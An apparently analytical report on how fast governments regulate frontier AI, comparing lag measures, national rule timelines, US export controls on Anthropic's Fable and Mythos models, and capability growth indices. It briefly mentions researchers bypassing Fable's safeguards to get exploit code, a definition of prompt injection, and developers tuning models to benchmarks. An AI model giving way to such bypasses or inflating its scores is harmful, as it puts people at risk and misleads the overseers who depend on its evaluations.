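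The three intervals are worth reporting separately because their total doesn't show how long each one took. Wedd recommends that regulators publish all four dates for each known failure, which would let anyone see this breakdown.

Wedd then compares AI with four older cases. The AI case is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a text so that a model reading it follows them instead of the user's instructions. The table below shows where each count starts and stops.

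| Case | Count starts with | Count stops with | Lag in Wedd's table |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Fatal crash, October 2018 | Regulators ground the aircraft, March 2019 | About 4.5 months |
| Three Mile Island | Nuclear accident, March 1979 | Shutdown of the site's other reactor, July 1979 | About 4 months |
| Vioxx, a painkiller | Clinical trial data, 2000 | US statute on drug safety, September 2007 | About 7 years |
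| Lehman Brothers | Bank collapse, September 2008 | Restrictions on banks' own trading, July 2015 | About 82 months |
| Prompt injection | Research paper, September 2022 | Enforced law that specifically requires protection; none yet | Over 40 months |

These endpoints have little in common. A regulator can ground an aircraft in a day, by emergency order under powers it already has. The Vioxx count stops at a statute, while the Lehman count continues for five years after the Dodd-Frank Act passed, until one of the act's main rules took effect. Wedd puts the act's passage 22 months after Lehman's collapse, so the choice of endpoint alone makes the financial lag almost four times as long.

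Requiring a statute would also make the aviation response look much slower. The US Congress passed a law to reform aircraft certification in December 2020, 26 months after the crash. Conversely, the AI response looks quick if an emergency order is enough. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data on 30 March 2023, 120 days after ChatGPT's release. That order concerned privacy, not prompt injection, but it was much more like grounding an aircraft than a new statute would be.

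The two counts also start from different kinds of events, the Boeing count from deaths and the AI count from researchers' description of a weakness. Wedd cites a flaw called EchoLeak, dated to January 2025, as the first case in which an attacker could use prompt injection to extract data from a commercial product without the user clicking on anything. If the AI count started there, the open lag in March 2026 would be 14 months instead of 42.

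The table doesn't follow the formula either. It measures lags from the crash, accident or collapse, but the formula measures them from documentation. The formula would give the Boeing case a lag of about minus six months, because the official reports that Wedd lists as documentation came out in September and October 2019, after the grounding. Three Mile Island would also have a negative lag, since the report listed as documentation appeared three months after the shutdown.

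For AI, the problem is how to define enforcement. Wedd defines T_enforce as the date when an authority can levy fines or halt deployment. The EU reached that point for general-purpose models in August 2026, which would make the lag for prompt injection about 47 months. But Wedd treats the lag as ongoing until some country enforces a law that specifically demands protection against prompt injection, which may never happen. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, without a separate article for each kind of attack. Under Wedd's stricter test, a government that writes broad rules can have an endless lag even if those rules work.

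The lag for AI exceeds only two of the four precedents, although Wedd concludes that it significantly exceeds all four. The lag was about 84 months for Vioxx and 82 for Lehman, and prompt injection would not pass 84 months until September 2029. Wedd describes the index as a proposal that needs further work and validation, and rightly points out that companies usually find a flaw before they publish it, so a lag measured from public documentation will tend to be too short. The index is useful as a list of dates to collect, but its scores should not be used to rank AI against other industries.

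### What counts as a response

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) offers a better rule for choosing the endpoint. The paper covers AI in machines that act in the physical world, such as warehouse robots and humanoids. Liu counts only a substantive response, one that changes an enforceable obligation, starts a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded programme to help people adjust, or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not end the lag.

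The test can be applied in the same way to every case, and Wedd's comparison lacks such a test. For the AI Act, it rules out the proposal and the political agreement. It is less clear whether August 2025 counts, because the duties applied then but nobody could enforce them. The word "enforceable" suggests August 2026 instead. The test would also exclude companies' voluntary commitments, however formal, unless an authority could enforce them. That is defensible for measuring legal obligation, but it would miss commitments that changed what companies did.

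Liu divides the lag differently from the economists. Observational lag is the time until public institutions can reliably see what is happening, institutional lag is the time they then need to respond, and distributive lag is the time until help reaches the workers or regions affected. Liu illustrates observational lag with a warehouse where robots take over moving goods while people still pick and pack. Nobody loses a job, so employment statistics show no change, although the work and the demand for labour have both shifted. A government that watches only those statistics won't know there is anything to respond to.

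The parts need not come one after another. Liu adds that time alone is an incomplete measure, because a regulator may react quickly to everything it sees and still be far behind if companies report only a small share of what they do. Liu would therefore publish the share of deployments covered by reporting alongside the number of days.

The AI Office moved fast, sending its first requests 22 days after it gained its powers. Yet Virkkunen admitted in Lisbon that the Commission lacked a complete picture of the summer's incidents, had learned of some from the press, and suspected that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The dates in the Act's timetable do not capture this observational lag. It was short for the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported before the public knew and longer for those that officials read about in the press, and it has not ended for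 any that the companies have missed.

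## How do responses in the United States, China and the EU compare?

China had binding rules for generative AI 154 days after GPT-4's release, while the EU took 872 days and California 1,024. The table gives the main dates for each measure, with days since GPT-4's release in brackets. Voluntary commitments are in separate rows at the bottom because no authority can enforce them.

| Measure | First proposal | Enactment | Application | Enforcement | Status on 4 December 2026 |
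|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures for generative AI | 11 April 2023 (28) | 10 July 2023 (118) | 15 August 2023 (154) | 15 August 2023 (154) | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | No public draft | 30 October 2023 (230) | 28 January 2024 (320) | 28 January 2024 (320) | Revoked 20 January 2025 (678) |
| California SB 1047 | 7 February 2024 (330) | – | – | – | Vetoed 29 September 2024 (565) |
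| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 (665) | 29 September 2025 (930) | 1 January 2026 (1,024) | 1 January 2026 (1,024) | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 (722) | 19 December 2025 (1,011) | 1 January 2027 (1,389) | 1 January 2027 (1,389) | Enacted, main duties not yet applied |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unconfirmed | Approved by June 2026 (at most 1,204) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Approved |
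| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 (−692) | 21 May 2024 (434) | 2 August 2025 (872) | 2 August 2026 (1,237) | In force |
| *Voluntary:* White House commitments | – | None; agreed 21 July 2023 (129) | None | None | Unenforceable |
| *Voluntary:* White House accord | – | None; signed 29 September 2026 (1,295) | None | None | Unenforceable |

The Illinois row has gaps because *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, calls the bill "recently approved". That could mean that the legislature passed it or that the governor signed it into law.

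The EU proposed a law first but, among the jurisdictions with rules in force, was the last to gain the power to enforce them. California's SB 53 was introduced 1,357 days after the Commission's proposal, yet California could penalise a developer 213 days before the Commission could. The main reason is that the AI Act's rules apply a year before they can be enforced. In every other jurisdiction in the table with confirmed dates, the rules apply and become enforceable on the same day.

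China's lag is short, but it is measured to a different kind of rule. The Interim Measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that stays inside a company or laboratory. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, label certain generated content and keep prohibited content out of the answers. A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment and an entry in a government register of algorithms. The Measures set no special duties for the most capable models, so a count limited to rules on catastrophic risks would exclude them.

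China was probably not responding to GPT-4 either. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published its draft only four weeks after the release, and OpenAI did not offer its models in mainland China. ChatGPT and its Chinese competitors are more likely causes. Baidu, a Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot two days after GPT-4, so counting from that event would shorten the lag by only two days. But the regulator's rules for "deep synthesis", a category that includes software for generating text and images, had applied since 10 January 2023. If those rules count as the response, China's lag from GPT-4 is −63 days.

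### Executive orders, agency rules and statutes

An executive order is fast because it needs only the president's signature, but the president can generally use only powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted. For the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110, President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The White House announced on 29 January 2024, a day after the deadline, that the department had done so.

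A later president can revoke an order just as quickly. President Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, 448 days after Biden signed it. The reporting duty had applied to developers for at most about 358 of those days.

Agency rules usually take longer, because the agency publishes a draft and invites comments. China's regulator took 90 days to turn its draft into the final Measures. In that time it softened some duties, including a requirement that generated content be true and accurate. In the United States, an agency normally has to respond to significant comments, and companies can challenge the final rule in court. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule under Biden's order on 11 September 2024. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order 131 days later.

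Legislatures can pass AI laws much faster than the EU passed the AI Act. California's SB 53 took 265 days from introduction to signature and New York's RAISE Act took 289, while the AI Act took 1,126 days from the Commission's proposal to final adoption. California laws usually take effect on the 1 January after they are signed, so developers had only 94 days between the signing of SB 53 and its first duties, compared with 378 days for the RAISE Act.

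California's long lag therefore comes mostly from a late start. Of the 1,024 days before SB 53 applied, 665 had passed before Senator Scott Wiener introduced it. Early versions dealt mainly with whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, and Wiener added the central duties, such as publishing a safety plan, only in July 2025.

Wiener had introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The legislature passed it that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. If he had signed it, most of its duties would have begun on 1 January 2025, exactly a year before those of SB 53. Newsom instead commissioned an expert report, which came out in June 2025, and signed SB 53 on the first anniversary of the veto.

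SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. Under SB 1047, developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the later state bills that CSIS compares in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan includes this requirement. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but then removed it, so the final text only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois did make outside evaluation compulsory.

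CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that reflect existing industry practice became law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act may have passed quickly partly because companies have less reason to fight a duty to publish safety plans that many of them already write. Laws that require something companies do not already do would probably take longer to pass.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

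The fastest binding response came from the US Commerce Department, which wrote to a single company, Anthropic. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the department required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it.

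Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. It applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide, including Americans, whom the letter had not ordered it to cut off.

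The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says their technique led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. It also says that several less capable models found the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit. The letter gave a broader reason. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might deploy the models.

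The legal basis had two parts, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to tell a company that it needs a licence because of a risk of military-intelligence use. This notice, known as an "is informed" letter, can be confidential, and the bureau does not have to publish a draft or invite comments before sending it.

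The department could act so quickly because it stretched these powers further than it ever had. Mayer Brown knew of no earlier case in which the department had treated access to an AI model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that using software remotely through the cloud was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the military-intelligence rule applies to specified countries, whereas the letter covered all foreign nationals. The essay also doubts that answering a user's prompt "releases" the underlying technology, since the user never sees the model's parameters or code.

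Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives raised similar doubts in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the law's requirements for public notice and consultation between agencies, and whether officials had tested other companies' models against the same standard. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

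The department lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Lutnick found that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) dates the end of the controls to 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

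The lag was three days from the release of Fable and Mythos 5, about two months from the restricted release of Mythos Preview in April, and 1,186 days from GPT-4. The three-day figure is the most informative because the letter named the models it covered. However, Anthropic says it worked with the US government and others to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the 9 June launch. The three-day figure therefore excludes the time when officials could have objected before anyone depended on the model.

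The case also shows that governments can sacrifice procedure when they respond very quickly. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but argued that it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic is an interested party, but the four members of Congress made much the same complaint. For Europeans, the letter meant that a foreign government had removed a model from their market. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

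### Voluntary commitments

Seven American AI companies agreed to safety commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023, 129 days after GPT-4's release. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release and to share information about risks. The commitments created no new legal duties, so they have no date of enactment, application or enforcement. If they counted as enactment, the United States would have responded almost as quickly as China.

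Companies announced the *Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments* on 21 May 2024, the same day the Council adopted the AI Act. A single list of responses would give both a lag of 434 days, although the commitments were promises and the Act was a law that could eventually lead to fines.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also a set of promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page text. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and report to an independent committee of its board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and does not specify who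 chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

Voluntary arrangements can still change what companies do. The Straits Times reports that in June 2026 OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first gave the model to a small group of vetted partners. No order required this. The government acted before the full launch, so the lag measured from that launch is negative, and a table of laws would not include the response. However, the request came within weeks of the letter to Anthropic, so OpenAI may have complied partly because it knew what the Commerce Department was willing to do.

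These arrangements are also harder to date. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order under which the government may examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reports that participation is voluntary. The order came seven days before Fable's release, but its date does not show when the framework it called for began operating. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, was still urging Trump to publish the framework. Outsiders could not check what companies had agreed to do under the order.

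### Is there a federal law yet?

Congress had passed no statute specifically to regulate frontier models by early December 2026. On 2 December, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that states were moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation. As of 4 December, the lag from GPT-4's release to a federal frontier AI statute was therefore at least 1,361 days.

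The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) dates its introduction to 23 July 2026, 1,227 days after GPT-4. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives June. The two dates may refer to different texts, because Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a discussion draft by the same two members on 4 June. The better date is 23 July, because a discussion draft is not yet a bill.

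The bill would require independent audits, continuing safety assessments and incident reports, according to Crowell & Moring. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development or use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That would give the department explicit power to take action similar to what it took against Anthropic under export law.

The bill's main difficulty is its effect on state laws. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would allow stricter state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in November. The current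 Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

Federal politicians have also tried to stop the states from responding. A budget bill would have barred state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium. In December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House opposed Utah's frontier AI bill, HB 286, in a letter in February 2026. A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, plans to reintroduce it in the next session. Utah's lag will then depend partly on the federal government, which has not passed its own law.

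### Vetoed, revoked and pending measures

How to record a failed measure depends on whether a study tracks bills or jurisdictions. A study of how long bills take should record SB 1047 as ending on day 565, when Newsom vetoed it, and should treat the veto as a different outcome from enactment. Leaving the bill out would make legislation look more successful than it is, and calling it pending would wrongly suggest that it might still pass. In a study of jurisdictions, a failed bill doesn't end the case. California's lag continued until SB 53 applied on day 1,024, and Utah's continues even though HB 286 failed.

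A revoked measure needs an end date as well as a start date. Executive Order 14110 imposed federal reporting duties on American developers from January 2024. Its revocation does not change when those duties began, but someone who reads only the start date will think they still apply.

Counting the days on which duties were in force avoids this mistake. Between GPT-4's release and 4 December 2026, China's Measures applied for 1,207 of 1,361 days, or 89 per cent. The AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models applied for 36 per cent of the period, those in Biden's order for about 26 per cent and those in SB 53 for 25 per cent. The federal duties began almost two years before California's, but the two shares are nearly equal, and California's is still growing.

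Some measures are abandoned before anyone has to comply with them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended export controls to the parameters of the most advanced models. Companies were due to start complying with most of it on 15 May, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown writes only that the administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, recording January 2025 as the enactment date would wrongly suggest that developers had faced the restriction, which never took practical effect.

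Lags for pending measures are harder to measure because the end date is in the future or may never come. On 4 December 2026, New York's safety duties and any British equivalent were still censored (the event being timed had not yet happened), as was the first fine under the AI Act. The British government had announced in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models, but Parliament had not passed such a law. As of 4 December, the New York and British lags from GPT-4's release were each at least 1,361 days, which is a useful minimum even though the final values are unknown.

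### How long did jurisdictions take?

Ignoring the censored cases when calculating a typical lag makes governments look too fast, because it removes the slowest ones. From GPT-4's release to the first binding duties for developers of generative or general-purpose models, China took 154 days, the US federal government 320, the EU 872 and California 1,024. New York and the UK had not yet reached that point. The median of the four completed cases is 596 days, or about 20 months.

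The Kaplan–Meier method, which comes from medical research, keeps the unfinished cases. It estimates the share of jurisdictions still waiting at each point in time. Whenever a jurisdiction gets its first duties, the previous share is multiplied by the fraction of those waiting that did not get them on that day:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ) for every event date tᵢ up to t

Here S(t) is the share of jurisdictions still waiting after t days, dᵢ is the number whose duties began on day tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still waiting just before that day. A censored jurisdiction counts in nᵢ until the last day it was known to be waiting.

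| Days from GPT-4 | What happened | Waiting just before | Multiply by | Share still waiting |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 154 | China's duties began | 6 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 320 | US federal duties began | 5 | 4/5 | 67% |
| 872 | EU duties began | 4 | 3/4 | 50% |
| 1,024 | California's duties began | 3 | 2/3 | 33% |
| 1,361 | Count ended; New York and UK still waiting | 2 | – | 33% |

The median is day 872, or about 29 months, the first day on which the share still waiting falls to half or below. This is nine months longer than the figure from completed cases alone, entirely because it includes New York and the UK.

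Here the result is the same as dividing the number still waiting by six, because both censored cases were still waiting after all the others were completed. The method matters more when information about a case stops earlier. If a researcher had followed a seventh jurisdiction only until day 600, and it had no duties by then, it would count among those waiting when China and the US federal government acted, but not when the EU did. The share still waiting after day 872 would be 6/7 × 5/6 × 3/4, or 54 per cent, and the median would move to day 1,024.

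New York shows why the correction is useful. If its duties begin as planned on 1 January 2027, that one case will raise the median of completed cases from 596 to 872 days. The Kaplan–Meier median will stay at 872, because it already counts New York as having waited longer than that.

The 29-month figure is still far from precise. With six cases, the estimated share still waiting after day 872 is 50 per cent, with a standard error of about 20 percentage points, which gives a rough 95 per cent interval of 10 to 90 per cent. Even that interval assumes a random sample, but the six are places that people often discuss because they have rules or have been expected to adopt them.

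Small changes to the selection of jurisdictions would change the median substantially. South Korea's AI Basic Act began to apply on 22 January 2026, 1,045 days after GPT-4, and adding it would raise the median to 1,024 days, or about 34 months. Counting the US federal government as having no duties yet, on the grounds that Biden's order did not last, would have the same effect. Adding Utah, Michigan and Massachusetts as jurisdictions without duties would leave no median, because more than half of the nine jurisdictions would have no duties yet. CSIS lists the Michigan and Massachusetts bills as at an earlier stage in June 2026.

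The cases also influence one another. New York's legislators could study California's bills, and federal opposition helped stop Utah's. The method assumes that censored jurisdictions have the same prospects as others that have waited as long. New York's law has a start date and the UK has no law, so treating them alike discards known information. The six events also differ in substance, from content rules for Chinese chatbots to reports on very large American training runs. The data support the looser statement that three of these six jurisdictions had imposed some binding duty within two and a half years of GPT-4, and two had imposed none after more than three and a half.

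## How many model generations pass while a rule is being made?

New York's RAISE Act took 289 days from introduction to signature in 2025. During that time, seven models each set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. China's regulator finished its Interim Measures in 90 days in 2023, and GPT-4 held the record throughout.

The table compares four measures, using the scores Epoch AI had on 1 September 2026. Epoch's list starts in 2023, so the AI Act's row begins with GPT-4's release instead of the Commission's proposal.

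| Measure | Period | Days | New record holders | Rise in the record ECI score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| China's Interim Measures | Draft to final text, April to July 2023 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| EU AI Act | GPT-4's release to final adoption, March 2023 to May 2024 | 434 | 3 | 2.6 |
| California SB 53 | Introduction to signature, January to September 2025 | 265 | 4 | 7.3 |
| New York RAISE Act | Introduction to signature, March to December 2025 | 289 | 7 | 12.4 |

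The two state bills took almost the same amount of time, and OpenAI's o1 held the record when legislators introduced each of them. The 5.1-point difference arose entirely after Newsom signed SB 53, when three more models took the record in under three months. The EU spent far longer on the AI Act after GPT-4's release, but the frontier barely moved in that time.

Whether seven new record holders amount to seven generations, or to one, depends on what a generation is.

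### Product names

Companies choose model names to sell products, and no rule ties a new number to a particular amount of progress. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, handled text, images and sound in one model, but scored only 2.6 points more than GPT-4. The reasoning model o1, released in December 2024, scored 13.9 points more than GPT-4o but got no new GPT number. GPT-5, released in August 2025, got a new number although it scored only 2.5 points more than o3-pro, previously OpenAI's best model. Counting only whole-number GPT releases therefore gives one new generation between March 2023 and August 2025, and dates it to one of the smaller gains.

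Models with the same version number can also be very different. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released 12 days later, scored 143.6.

Whole version numbers are a rough guide to progress over longer periods. Epoch AI compared the benchmark gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found dramatic improvements in both steps, although it used the benchmarks that mattered at the time and warns that no single objective measure exists. Those steps took 1,006 and 877 days. GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5 after only 392 days, but we can't tell from the name whether this step was as large.

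Using model names to compare companies is harder still. Google replaced its Pro and Flash labels with Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon in late 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards.

### Changes of the leading model

A simpler approach is to count how often a new model takes first place, which requires only a ranking and not an estimate of how much better each model is. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, and the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports 17 changes of leader since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

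The count can mislead because a narrow win adds as much to it as a large one. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points, far too little to be sure that it was the better model. In September 2024, o1-mini, a small reasoning model, beat the previous record by 6.6 points. The count also rises when several companies' models have similar scores, or when one company releases small updates more often, even if the frontier advances no faster.

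Even the ranking of models already released can change. In an earlier edition of Epoch's table, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. By September 2026 Epoch had recalculated the scores, and Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 moved past Gemini 4 Carbon on a competing index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. But Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, a day before Google released Carbon. A change of leader can therefore depend on when an evaluator publishes its scores as well as on when companies release their models.

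### ECI points

The ECI gives the size of each step. A single benchmark can't do this for long, because models eventually answer nearly everything correctly, and further progress no longer shows. Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks of different difficulty. It assumes that a model's expected score on each one follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2. A model at 130 should score about 12 per cent, one at 140 should score 50 per cent, and one at 150 should score 88 per cent. Between 160 and 170, the expected score rises only from 98 to nearly 100 per cent, so the benchmark is little use for comparing models in that range and Epoch needs a harder one.

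Epoch estimates the benchmarks' difficulties together with the models' capabilities, using cases in which several models have taken the same tests. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch stresses that scores are informative only when comparing models. In theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

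A ten-point gain on the general index might bring no new risk, or it might take a model past the level at which it can find serious software flaws by itself. A specialised model can also score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field. A regulator concerned mainly with hacking would do better to use Epoch's separate cybersecurity index.

Scores also shift when Epoch adds data, even for models that nobody has retested. Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 in the table for Epoch's analysis of the acceleration in AI progress, 153.4 in its table on GPT-4's lead and 153.1 in the September table. Differences this small hardly matter over a year, but a study should take all its scores from one edition.

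A harder problem is that developers can train models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch reduces the effect by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but says the index may still overestimate some models. It sees some evidence that developers of downloadable models do this more aggressively, so those models may be further behind than their scores suggest.

Safeguards can distort scores too. When Claude Fable 5 flagged a prompt as risky, most evaluators received a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that they could count the refusal as a failure or send the prompt to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks to the older model on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in its index. Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was not public, so independent evaluators could not test it. The public record may therefore understate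 the capabilities already available to Anthropic's selected partners.

Finally, the ECI combines test scores and leaves out speed and cost. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes. The index would reflect the seven-point gain but not the nearly halved working time, which could matter a great deal if someone used the model for attacks.

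### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress in a unit that is easier to picture: the length of the tasks a model can do. It gives people with the right skills a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a skilled person, b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent, so a model with a one-hour horizon fails half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works.

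Progress between two models is best counted in doublings:

doublings = log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes, which is almost six doublings in 877 days. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 ECI points roughly matched one doubling of the horizon when it launched the index. At that rate, the 23.8 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would equal just under five doublings. The two measures broadly agree, but the conversion is too rough to compare one law with another.

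METR also revises its figures. *Time Horizon 1.1* added tasks and included new estimates for older models. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut is about a third of a doubling, or about four weeks of progress at the pace METR reported in January, a doubling every 89 days.

The larger problem is that METR is running out of long tasks. It estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, METR has no data to show the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. Longer tasks would solve this, but they are expensive because skilled people have to spend days on each one.

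This ceiling affects the estimate for the AI Act. GPT-5 came out five days after the Act's duties began to apply, so its 214-minute horizon is a fair estimate for that date. By the start of enforcement a year later, the best horizon was at least 16 hours. That is an increase of more than two doublings, but it could have been three or four, so the ECI is the more useful measure for that year.

### The AI Act in capability points

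The table applies the number of record holders and the ECI to the AI Act. Each row starts where the one above it ends, and all scores come from the September 2026 edition.

| Period | Days | New record holders | Record at the end | Rise in ECI points |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| GPT-4's release to political agreement | 270 | 0 | GPT-4, 126.2 | 0 |
| Political agreement to entry into force | 236 | 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 3.8 |
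| Entry into force to application | 366 | 5 | o3-pro, 147.5 | 17.5 |
| Application to enforcement | 365 | 8 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 15.0 |
| Total | 1,237 | 17 | – | 36.3 |

The record rose by 3.8 points in the first 506 days after GPT-4's release and by 17.5 points in the next 366. The two years between the European law's entry into force and its enforcement make up 59 per cent of the lag in days but 90 per cent of the lag in capability, so Europe fell behind the frontier mostly after it had finished making the law.

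Legislators could hardly have planned for this pace, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models six weeks after the Act entered into force. From then on, according to Epoch AI, the record rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year on the trend for models without reasoning. At 6 points a year, the 17.5 points gained before application would have taken almost three years. Epoch AI had earlier dated the acceleration to April 2024 and put it at 90 per cent, but in METR's time horizons it found a 40 per cent acceleration from October 2024.

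The number of record holders rises from five to eight between the last two periods, but the gain in points falls from 17.5 to 15.0 because the later steps were smaller. Someone who counted only record holders would wrongly conclude that AI progress had sped up again after August 2025.

The gain was larger in the year after entry into force than before it, even at the unfavourable ends of the uncertainty ranges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130, and Epoch's 90 per cent interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the gain before entry into force could be anything from zero to about nine points. For o3-pro the interval is 146.0 to 151.3, which puts the gain in the following year between 16 and 21 points.

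The contrast between the last two years is weaker. If the duties had applied a week later, GPT-5 would have held the record, and the gains would have been 20.0 and 12.5 points. Epoch's trend lines smooth out these timing effects and give gains of about 4, 18 and 14 points for the last three periods in the table. The 14-point figure requires extending the trend about eight weeks beyond the last record holder.

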